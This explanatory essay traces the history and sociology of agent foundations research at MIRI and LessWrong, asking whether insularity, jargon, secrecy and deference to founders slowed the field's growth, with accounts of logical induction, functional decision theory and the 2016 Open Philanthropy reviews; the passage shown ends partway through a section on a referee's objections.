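# Insularity, deference to founders and the slow growth of agent foundations

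## What agent foundations is and what the complaint about its culture says

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of agents, meaning systems that form beliefs, pursue goals and choose actions. Its researchers look for precise theories of how such a system should reason, make decisions and trust the successors it builds. They intend this as groundwork for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. As Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety work every year, described the plan in December 2025, researchers would first seek to understand agents and optimisation rigorously, whatever hardware they run on. They would then work out what is impossible and what any aligned system would need. Finally, they would use those results to design systems that stay safe while they inspect and rewrite themselves.

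A commenter on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), a published conversation between three people in the field, listed these as core questions: how having goals works, how stable goals are, and whether a system could optimise hard but only within certain limits. The commenter compared the work to climate science, where a scientist may have joined the field to reduce harm but spends the working day asking how the climate behaves.

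One example is the question of what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that it has neither proved nor refuted, such as that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Standard probability theory requires that if A logically implies B, then P(B) ≥ P(A), so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Because the digit follows from the axioms, its probability of being a 7 must be 0 or 1. The sensible answer for a reasoner who cannot do the calculation is 1/10, but that violates the requirement. "Logical induction" is one attempt at better rules. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a bounded sum.

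Nate Soares (2018), writing with colleagues at the institute where logical induction originated, conceded that machine-learning researchers had no use for it but said that usefulness to them was never the point. The advance was that someone could now write down a theory of the matter, which no one could do a few years earlier. The institute calls this kind of gain deconfusion, which means getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares compares it to infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which an educated 20-year-old can now handle, thanks to concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

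### MIRI, LessWrong and the circle around them

That institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its original aim was to speed up AI development, but Yudkowsky turned it towards the dangers of AI once he began to worry about them. It took its present name in 2013 and published a research agenda for agent foundations in 2014. By 2024, it had moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

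Yudkowsky founded the online forum LessWrong, and many of its regulars treat the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning and AI, as shared background. Much agent foundations work appears on LessWrong or its companion site, the Alignment Forum, where only admitted members can post directly.

The rationalist community is the social and intellectual circle that formed around those essays and that forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), some of its AI safety researchers almost exclusively live with, date and spend time online with one another. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops that teach the community's reasoning techniques. In 2018 its president, Anna Salamon, also sat on MIRI's board, and the two organisations ran workshops together for computer scientists MIRI might want to hire.

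Very few people have done agent foundations for a living. In September 2025, active organisations in technical AI safety had about 620 full-time equivalents. Eight were at groups devoted to agent foundations: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. MIRI had about ten before it ended its work in the area in 2024. These numbers are rough. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, corrected the entry on his group in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* to two full-time equivalents, averaged over that year. A count by organisation also misses people who work alone, or at universities without calling their work agent foundations.

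The three speakers in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* wanted the name to cover much more than "old-school MIRI-type" work in decision theory and logic. Even if this broader definition tripled the number of people in the field, there would be only a few dozen.

### Five habits and the steps they block

The complaint is that the community did this to itself: its own habits kept out people who could have contributed. Parts of it come from outside. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told Transformer that academics long felt towards the AI safety community the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Her remark concerns researchers worried about existential risk in general, of whom agent foundations people are a small fraction, so it is weak evidence about them in particular. (Transformer's main funder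 is also one of the largest donors to AI safety, which makes the outlet a partial insider.)

A mathematician who might have joined agent foundations had to hear of the field, understand it, gain entry, and stay. The complaint is about five habits that do harm at different steps in this process.

Private vocabulary makes the field hard for outsiders to understand. Soares wrote that many people who come across MIRI's writing find its outlook "weird/silly/wrong" and never return, while others come to accept it after months or years of exposure. The suggested remedy was more exposure: the Sequences in book form, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, CFAR workshops, or "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI". These are poorly suited to a logician who wants to know what a theorem is for. Five years later, one of the speakers in *What’s next for the field of Agent Foundations?* still knew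 of no good introduction to send to an academic, especially none that looked legitimate enough to justify a research project. Commenters suggested a recent talk and a reading course that partly met this need.

Recruiting through acquaintances makes people outside the circle less likely to hear that there is anything to join, and those who do apply compete with friends of the person reading the applications. Altair, describing how he vetted applicants for Dovetail, told Transformer that "it's just so much easier" with someone he already knows, whereas a stranger from the internet needs checking. That checking is a considerable burden for a team of two or five. Outsiders could still apply to MIRI, though Soares listed that option last, after routes such as talking to an acquaintance on the staff or attending a workshop open only to people the recruiter judged good enough.

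In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. This secrecy left outsiders with both less to read and less chance to show their ability by building on the institute's current work. MIRI expected this, and Soares listed a "harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers" first among the policy's drawbacks. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* called MIRI a "central point of failure" for learning, because in some research areas nobody really knew what its staff had tried or why it had failed. A newcomer could spend a year on a dead end that someone at MIRI had already explored. But the policy cannot explain why the field was so small before 2018.

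Deference means holding a view, or choosing a project, because a trusted person does, without having checked the reasons. It mostly affects the last step, when someone with a different idea of what the problem is finds that colleagues judge that idea by what Yudkowsky thinks, and leaves. It can also affect hiring, if the people hiring treat agreement with the founders as a sign of good judgement. MIRI used to require what Soares called "extremely close fit" on research taste, and in 2018 relaxed this to "fairly close". Two people can share a taste without deference, by reaching the same view of a problem independently. But a record of who got hired would look much the same in either case, which makes deference the hardest of the five to demonstrate.

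The last complaint is that urgency and the belief that the world is at stake wore people out, and so affected who stayed. Soares wrote that MIRI placed a high value on weekends, holidays and avoiding burnout, and on the same page called it "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job". He also wrote that anyone joining the most exciting projects had to live in Berkeley. That condition alone might rule out a mathematician with a university job and a family in another country, whatever the culture was like.

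### Rival explanations

The same small numbers have four other possible explanations. The problems may be so hard to state, and progress on them so hard to check, that few people would get anywhere no matter how the field was run. MIRI may have set its hiring bar so high that it rejected most capable applicants. The few donors who pay for most non-commercial alignment research may have preferred to fund other branches. And deep learning may have drawn talented people away by offering faster results and much better pay.

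These accounts make different predictions, so evidence could in principle distinguish them. If the hiring bar slowed growth, MIRI's files should contain many applications from qualified strangers and few offers. If the culture deterred people, applications should be scarce, or strangers should have fared worse than acquaintances of equal ability. If money was the limit, entry should rise and fall with grants, after some delay. Soares gives a small piece of evidence about money, reporting that by 2018 MIRI regarded funding as less of a bottleneck than it had been, though still something of one.

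If deep learning drew people away from agent foundations, that should show in what they chose to work on instead. Chris Leong (2022), in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, pointed out that someone who fails to break into safety research based on machine learning can use at least part of what they learned in a highly paid industry job, whereas hardly any employer wants what people learn for agent foundations. That difference could deter a cautious graduate student who has had no contact with the rationalist community.

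Testing whether the difficulty of the problems explains the slow growth requires a different comparison, with the same research done somewhere that has none of the suspect habits, such as an ordinary philosophy or computer science department. If the research grows slowly there too, the culture is not the main cause. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Alex Altair, 2025) gives reason to take this explanation seriously. Altair describes days of reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and says he has never felt the need for an experiment. The powerful agents that interest him do not exist yet, and he thinks existing models do not display what he is trying to understand.

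A sceptical commenter wrote a reply longer than Altair's post. The commenter argued that people and current AI models are both agents of a sort, and that anyone can query the models cheaply. If a theory of agency has nothing to offer about either, the commenter saw little reason to expect it to hold for the first dangerous system. The commenter also suspected that the theory of computation, Altair's model of a successful armchair science, was a lucky exception among the many intuitive notions that people have tried to formalise. Another commenter replied with a list of successes that began in pure thought, from Einstein's thought experiments to information theory. Who was right matters less to the history of the field than the fact that the sceptic had read the case for it and was unconvinced. Some of the missing researchers may also have understood the field well enough and decided not to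 join it.

Comparing agent foundations with other alignment research is the most promising test, because much of that research grew up around the same forum and depends on the same donors. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, rose about twentyfold in the three years before Transformer's article. If rationalist culture repelled outsiders in general, it would have held back those applications too. The growth is therefore evidence against blaming the culture as a whole, though weaker evidence against blaming habits peculiar to MIRI, such as the secrecy policy.

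The causes are also hard to separate. One commenter on Leong's post objected that the problem was the kind of research, not the route into it. On this view the work is "preparadigmatic", meaning that nobody yet knows the right concepts to use or the right skills to teach, and MIRI, even with its internships, "does not know how to efficiently produce new theoretical researchers". If that is correct, no one can write an entrance exam, and people choosing colleagues will rely on personal acquaintance and shared taste. Part of what critics call culture would then result from the difficulty of the problems, and reforming it would bring in fewer people than they hope. The culture could also slow progress on the problems, since a group that hires people who think alike is less likely to meet someone who would state the problem better.

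### The people who never came

Most testimony about this community comes from people who joined it. Their accounts can be honest and detailed and still not answer the main question, which is what share of candidates joined. Suppose a hundred capable mathematicians come across MIRI's writing, ninety give up in the first week, ten join, and nine of the ten report that everyone was welcoming. Now suppose instead that only ten come across it, all ten join, and nine report the same. Interviews with members would find 90 per cent satisfaction in both cases, even though the field lost ninety people in the first and none in the second.

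Accounts from people who were unhappy in the field have the same gap. Someone who left after two bad years got through the first three steps, so their story is evidence about staying and perhaps about entry. It is weak evidence about people who never heard of the field or could not make sense of it. Vocabulary and acquaintance would have most of their effect at those two steps. Soares's admission that many readers drop MIRI for good does concern such people, but it is an insider's impression, and he gives no number.

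Some would-be entrants left a public record. LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Agent Foundations* includes more than twenty, most of them from the winter of 2025–26, that had a single point and no comments. One is about AI agents for customer service, and several others have titles that promise a complete new physics or ethics of mind, so a reader would have to judge each post on its merits to tell whether the field was ignoring outsiders or just filtering posts in the ordinary way. These posts also come only from people who cared enough to write. To learn about people who never posted, someone would have to ask logicians, decision theorists and theoretical computer scientists whether they had heard of agent foundations and, if so, why they did something else.

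## 2000–2013: A research programme grows around one writer and his readers

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its first official mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its goals fit reasonably well with what humans want. He found his first readers on a few mailing lists, including SL4, which had started that February for people interested in superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival.

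The recruitment plan goes back to April 2003, when Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute (SIAI) needed "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract them by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. Over the next few years he instead wrote a very long series of posts for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. These posts grew into the Sequences, which Yudkowsky used as initial content for the new LessWrong in February 2009. In its review of that year, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there.

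In February 2010 he published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would. The novel gave readers another introduction to his ideas and ran until March 2015.

All this gave recruits an unusual route into research. A LessWrong reader met Yudkowsky's views on how to think first and came to his research problems later, if at all, whereas a doctoral student usually picks a problem and then gets used to the people who work on it. In a survey of nearly 1,200 LessWrong users in about 2012, a quarter had read almost all of the Sequences, which run to more than a million words, and only about a tenth had read none. This route would have put off logicians who disliked the essays but might have liked the mathematics, though nobody knows how many there were.

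For a while the institute also funded a different line of research. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became its director of research in 2007 and used a grant from it to launch OpenCog, an attempt to build general AI. Eleven interns worked on the project in the summer of 2008. After the institute's executive director left in early 2009, the institute played OpenCog down, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. These changes removed the main alternative to research on Yudkowsky's questions.

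### Decision theory on a forum

Many of those questions belonged to decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. A favourite test case was Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed one only if it expects the player to leave the open box alone. The money is either there or not by the time the player chooses, so a player using ordinary causal reasoning takes both boxes. But if the predictor is right with probability p, players who take only the closed box average p × $1,000,000, while players who take both average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The first average is larger whenever p is above 0.5005.

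Yudkowsky's answer was "timeless decision theory", or TDT. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of the computation it runs everywhere that computation appears, including in the predictor's model of the agent, so it takes one box. The puzzle is contrived for people, but less so for a program whose code others can read or copy.

LessWrong's readers argued over such cases in posts, comments and emails, and some of their ideas lasted. One example concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version with programs as players, each program can read the other's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. This seems circular, because each program's choice depends on the other's.

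Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem implies that it can also prove P. Here P is "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

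The later paper on this result cites an early participant for its main idea. Nobody needed a degree or a job at the institute to take part in the forum, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint about outsiders. Academics who wanted to build on TDT had a harder time, because nobody had written it up in the format and vocabulary of their field.

### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's concessions

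The most thorough outside assessment of the institute in these years came from Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In an earlier GiveWell (2010) post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. When Karnofsky (2011) asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing, the first item was a plan to consult a panel of recognised experts on topics such as diet and nutrition.

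In May 2012, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone who would be interested would see it there.

Much of the essay was about ideas. Karnofsky argued, for example, that an advanced AI need not be an agent. It could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He found practically nothing about this possibility in the institute's public writing.

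Karnofsky also thought that staff and supporters believed themselves to be unusually rational without good evidence. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which can be enjoyable without showing that the author can play. Objectively impressive achievements would have persuaded him, but he saw few.

He also thought the belief was harmful. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, it often seemed to blame their inferior rationality, when it should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments. He thought it was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, because it looked for people who shared its preconceptions. In his view, it also put little effort into engaging critics compared with engaging people who were "naturally drawn to it".

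That is very close to the charge of insularity. But Karnofsky worked from public material, had never interacted with Yudkowsky, and named no qualified person the institute had turned away. His essay is good evidence of how the institute looked to a patient outsider, but less so of what happened to people who applied.

The isolation was only partial. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange with Karnofsky in which Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit that he was right. The leading AI textbook also began discussing Friendly AI and citing Yudkowsky in its 2009 edition.

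The institute accepted a good deal of the criticism. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, answered first in a long comment under the essay. He wrote that before September 2011 the institute had very few peer-reviewed publications and no list of the research problems it was working on. Writing the list took him 16 hours. He had also contracted Rachael Briggs, a philosopher with a strong record in decision theory, to explain TDT for a leading philosophy journal. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

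The institute failed to call people who had already agreed to help, and neither the difficulty of the problems nor a lack of money can explain that. The cause may have been amateurism more than disdain for outsiders. Muehlhauser said the institute had also neglected basic bookkeeping and other advice found in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and a commenter who had watched several small charities grow thought such lapses were quite normal.

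Muehlhauser (2012) gave his full answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He defended the time it had spent on LessWrong, the novel and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. A research team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted mathematicians who cared about AI risk, and he argued that the institute had to build a movement before it could find either. He called the novel "surprisingly successful" at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists around the world, and a commenter asked what the evidence for this was.

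Movement-building also affected how the institute judged newcomers. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, someone who knew the visiting fellows programme from the inside recalled its points system. Fellows scored for writing conference papers and for karma, the votes that LessWrong users give one another's posts. They got nothing for administrative work, apart from cleaning the house and giving people lifts. This is one person's recollection, but it is the most concrete evidence from the period of how readers could influence the institute's judgement of fellows. A fellow whom Yudkowsky's readers found dull or wrong-headed would score badly, however good the mathematics, unless a conference accepted the paper.

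### Waiting for the problems

The institute changed direction soon afterwards. It held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, sold the Singularity Summit in December and took the name MIRI in January 2013. In April it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

Outsiders still depended on Yudkowsky to tell them what to work on. Muehlhauser had promised in his reply that Yudkowsky would write a series of posts on open problems in Friendly AI, and one reader complained that the answer to every question seemed to be in "Eliezer's next Sequence". Fifteen months later, Yudkowsky said in a strategy meeting that he still needed to describe a bunch of open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft" (MIRI, 2014). Muehlhauser had tried for years to get the unwritten knowledge of Yudkowsky and a colleague onto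 paper, and had concluded that paying them more would not speed this up.

Three outsiders came to that meeting in October 2013: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there. Karnofsky said the problem was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed a decentralised, diverse community of brilliant academics. Steinhardt added that MIRI was ignoring entire academic fields, each of which probably held at least one good idea. Muehlhauser was puzzled, because he thought of much of his daily work as engaging with academia, and Yudkowsky pointed out that he himself had just lectured at MIT.

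They disagreed more sharply about how to hand problems over. In the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt and Amodei held that a description in plain English was enough, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought people who could do that were rare, and that MIRI had to get a problem "80% or 50% solved" before it could farm it out. If he was right, the field could grow only as fast as a few people in Berkeley could prepare problems, however welcoming it was to outsiders. But MIRI was holding back work that outsiders could have started on if Steinhardt and Amodei were right. MIRI could have tested this with little effort by sending a rough list of problems to a few departments.

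One problem, which MIRI called the Löbian obstacle, had already reached that stage. An AI that rewrites itself should have a proof that its successor's conclusions are sound. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true, so the AI cannot have such a proof for a successor that reasons as it does. Steinhardt had thought MIRI believed its researchers must overcome this obstacle to build safe AI. Yudkowsky replied that it might never come up in a real AI, and that it was valuable because it was defined precisely enough for other people to work on. He had told Steinhardt this several times and could not understand why the point had been so hard to get across, but Steinhardt had only skimmed the paper that explained it.

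A friendly Stanford computer scientist who talked to Yudkowsky in person had misread the programme's best-defined problem, so a stranger reading a blog had little chance of understanding it. In conversation notes that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt suggested to Muehlhauser that "cultural distance and communication distance" might be a bigger problem for MIRI than inferential distance, the community's term for the number of unfamiliar steps in an argument. He would have begun with badly engineered software and the growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but said that some people were not excited about the framing.

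### One who left and the readers who came

A former research associate described this period in a 2026 comment. The associate had joined the institute, while it still had its old name, hoping to do decision-theory mathematics, but found less of the kind they liked than expected. They also received a great many emails about saving the world, perhaps several a day for months. They tried hard to follow them on top of a job at Google, felt overwhelmed, and left the programme later that year. They accused no one, and thought the subject of the emails hardly mattered and could as well have been knitting.

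This is one person's memory, recorded more than a decade later, and that person had no trouble getting in. The associate came for mathematics and left because the institute had too little of it. The account doesn't mention deference or private vocabulary. It fits Karnofsky's impression, from outside, that most of the institute's time went on things other than research, and Muehlhauser's concession about the order of its work.

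Richard Ngo, who wrote the retrospective under which that comment appeared, drew a more favourable lesson from the same years. People worried about AI tried to win over prestigious figures, especially in Silicon Valley, but Ngo thinks many of those figures discussed advanced AI less sensibly than anonymous LessWrong commenters. Ngo says the Harry Potter novel, which did almost the opposite of courting prestige, was much more successful at recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment.

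There is some support for this. By about 2013 the novel was the most common answer Muehlhauser got when he asked newly useful people, such as donors and workshop participants, how they had found MIRI. Timelines also records that it was the first contact with MIRI for several of its larger donors. But Muehlhauser could only ask people who had turned up, and how donors found MIRI doesn't show how researchers did. Ngo doesn't count recruits by route. Ngo also took up agent foundations late, in about 2024, after being fairly dismissive of it for five years while working as a research engineer, as a doctoral candidate in philosophy, and then in forecasting and AI governance.

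A LessWrong survey that included four reasoning questions from CFAR offers a rough check on how clearly the novel's readers thought. The roughly 250 people who had come through the novel did about as well as other users, getting 64 per cent of the answers right against 66 per cent. Those who had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days got 74 per cent. Four questions cannot measure talent for research, and the few who went on to work on alignment may have been far above the average.

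## 2013–2018: Papers, forums and a vocabulary outsiders did not share

In 2014 MIRI published the list of problems that outsiders had wanted from it, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Most of its research over the next two years dealt with these problems. An academic who had never met Yudkowsky could now judge the programme by its papers, and in 2016 a funder asked several academics to do so.

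Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) why two of the topics mattered for AI. Suppose a function f takes an AI's possible next action and returns a number for how good the universe would be if the AI took that action. To choose well, the AI must find an action that gives a large number. Nobody can calculate f in full, so the AI has to make sensible guesses about computations it cannot finish. MIRI called this problem logical uncertainty, and the distant digit of pi is a small case of it. Decision theory matters because "if the AI took that action" can mean several things, and each meaning gives a different function. Soares worried that nobody knew how to do either part properly, even in principle.

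### A result in two halves

In April 2016 MIRI released two papers on logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* described a way to assign probabilities that respects logic. If a reasoner knows that two claims exclude each other, the probabilities it gives them add up to at most 1, even before it knows whether either is true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* described a way to learn from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner using this method should consider a far-off digit equally likely to be a 3 or a 5, although nobody has proved that all digits appear equally often.

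MIRI wanted one reasoner that could do both, but the simplest methods for the two tasks clashed. Its attempts to combine them led to logical induction, the betting-market theory, later that year. Soares agreed that neither April paper was very compelling by itself, and said MIRI cared about how the two fitted together. Anyone who read only one would have had trouble seeing the point.

### The 2016 review

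Staff from GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures jointly ran Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its executive director, Karnofsky, had criticised MIRI in 2012. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would add. Its four technical advisers were Steinhardt, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky at the 2013 strategy meeting, and Christiano had worked with MIRI on earlier research. Two of the four advisers read each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of the eight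 saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on the separate question of whether the agenda would make AI safer.

Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. The larger grant would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, a large number for such a small field.

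MIRI's way of writing could have caused the poor verdict, or the reviewers could have understood the papers and thought little of them. The five external reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) help distinguish the two explanations.

| Paper | On the writing | On the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Exceptionally good | An important milestone |
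| *Inductive Coherence*, first reviewer | Clear | Not particularly interesting |
| *Inductive Coherence*, second reviewer | Could be clearer, especially the abstract | Not extremely impressive, though others might disagree |
| *Asymptotic Convergence*, first reviewer | Could be much better; unclear notation | Simple main ideas, gaps in the proofs |
| *Asymptotic Convergence*, second reviewer | Generally good, but loose proofs | Adds very little |

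Bad writing cannot be the main reason for the verdict, because two reviewers had few complaints about the prose and still did not value the results. One of the internal reviewers thought *Inductive Coherence* was much better written than the average conference submission but was not optimistic about its usefulness. The second reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two.

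Much of the disagreement was about what counts as progress. The first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that its algorithm runs in doubly exponential time, which would make it hopelessly slow on any real problem. Soares replied that earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which he considered an advance. The same reviewer wrote that MIRI's people were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares said this was partly deliberate. MIRI looked for questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, because it expected to add more there than on questions academics were already likely to take up. That strategy would have reduced academic interest in its work somewhat even if every paper had been clear.

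Yudkowsky had another reason to expect poor marks. In comments he wrote before the reviews, he predicted that the ideas that eventually made AI safe would be simple, and would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. This is a normal question about a mathematics paper, but Yudkowsky thought it was irrelevant. He may have been right, but outsiders have very little they can use to check the progress of a field that works this way.

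MIRI's presentation did some damage. The first reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why the authors had ignored the simplest standard algorithm. Soares answered that it fails, and that they had built an example in the third section to show this. The reviewer, plainly an expert, had not seen that the example answered the question. The reviewer also complained that MIRI had reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation. Soares defended the departure from the standard framework but conceded that the notation was "surely more unusual than it needed to be", since MIRI's people did not come from that subfield.

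When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, he made a broader admission. He was more confident than the reviewers that the April papers were important steps, but he wrote that if the reviewers could not see this, MIRI might have explained the work poorly, or the importance of the results might be hard to judge from the papers alone. Before the reviews came in, he gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20 per cent chance of a "good" from an external reviewer and *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8 per cent chance. MIRI warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long conversations, whether or not MIRI had made real progress.

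If that warning was sound, the reviews are poor evidence about the quality of the work but fairly good evidence of a barrier, because MIRI itself did not expect a capable computer scientist to grasp the point by reading. Soares attributed this to mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to pass on. A professor in another city who spent a week reading MIRI's papers would still have lacked the intuitions that came from talking to people in Berkeley.

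The paper that did best was the one that fit most easily into an existing field. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* concerns software that checks a new version of itself before installing it, which runs into the Löbian obstacle. The paper uses a tower, in which a program that can survive n rounds of checking approves a successor that can survive n − 1, and a taller tower requires stronger assumptions about the existence of very large sets. One author, Ramana Kumar, was a major contributor to HOL, a logic that proof-checking software uses, and the paper appeared at that field's conference. Soares recalled that it left out the AI motivation entirely, and he gave it only a 10 per cent chance of a "good". Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The familiar setting may have helped, but the reviewer also described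 a harder piece of work, so the setting alone does not explain the result.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so excited about MIRI's technical work, and most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. This was only one reader, but the review showed that an outsider to MIRI could appreciate the mathematics once there was a strong enough result.

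The most direct criticism of MIRI's manner came from its funder, Open Philanthropy, which believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It thought this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear that others would associate them with MIRI. This is nearly the same as the complaint about culture, and Open Philanthropy had talked to both sides for years. However, it gave no names or numbers, and it was describing attitudes to AI risk generally.

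### Newcomb's problem in two vocabularies

Decision theory is a better test of the complaint about vocabulary, because philosophers were already working on the same puzzles. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) used Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, as one of its main test cases. In the paper's version, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the open box holds the usual $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.

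Philosophers had two main theories of what to do. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Learning that one had taken only the closed box would be excellent news, because the box would then almost certainly be full:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. If q is the probability that the closed box is already full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is, and philosophers say that it "dominates". An agent who reasons this way usually gets $1,000.

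A philosopher would already know the terms used so far, even "counterpossible", which comes from the existing literature and means a supposition that is logically impossible. The new terms were "functional decision theory" (FDT), proposed as a successor to timeless decision theory, and "subjunctive dependence".

Like an agent who follows timeless decision theory, an agent who follows FDT chooses as if it were setting the output of a function. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both are computing the same sum. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and choosing a green one in Paris would not change the color of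 the one in Tokyo. A good predictor is like the second calculator because it runs a model of the agent's reasoning. When the agent imagines taking one box, it therefore also imagines that the predictor foresaw this, and so it takes one box.

A second puzzle shows why the new term is useful. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion in the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent following evidential decision theory refrains, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent following FDT smokes, because a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. Causal decision theory gives the same answer here but loses the million in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule that gets both cases right, so they needed a term for what distinguishes a predictor from a lesion.

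Their choice of the word "subjunctive" was unlucky, because philosophers already used it for statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", and a popular version of causal decision theory consists of weighing such statements. A philosopher who knew every word in the phrase could therefore still come away with the wrong theory. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives a plainer version without special terms, which is to choose the output of your decision algorithm that has the best effects wherever that algorithm runs.

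### Two papers about one theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed "Functional Decision Theory" for a philosophy journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He works on decision theory and called many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts gems. The paper had already been revised once, and Schwarz recommended another revision with major changes, but the editors rejected the paper.

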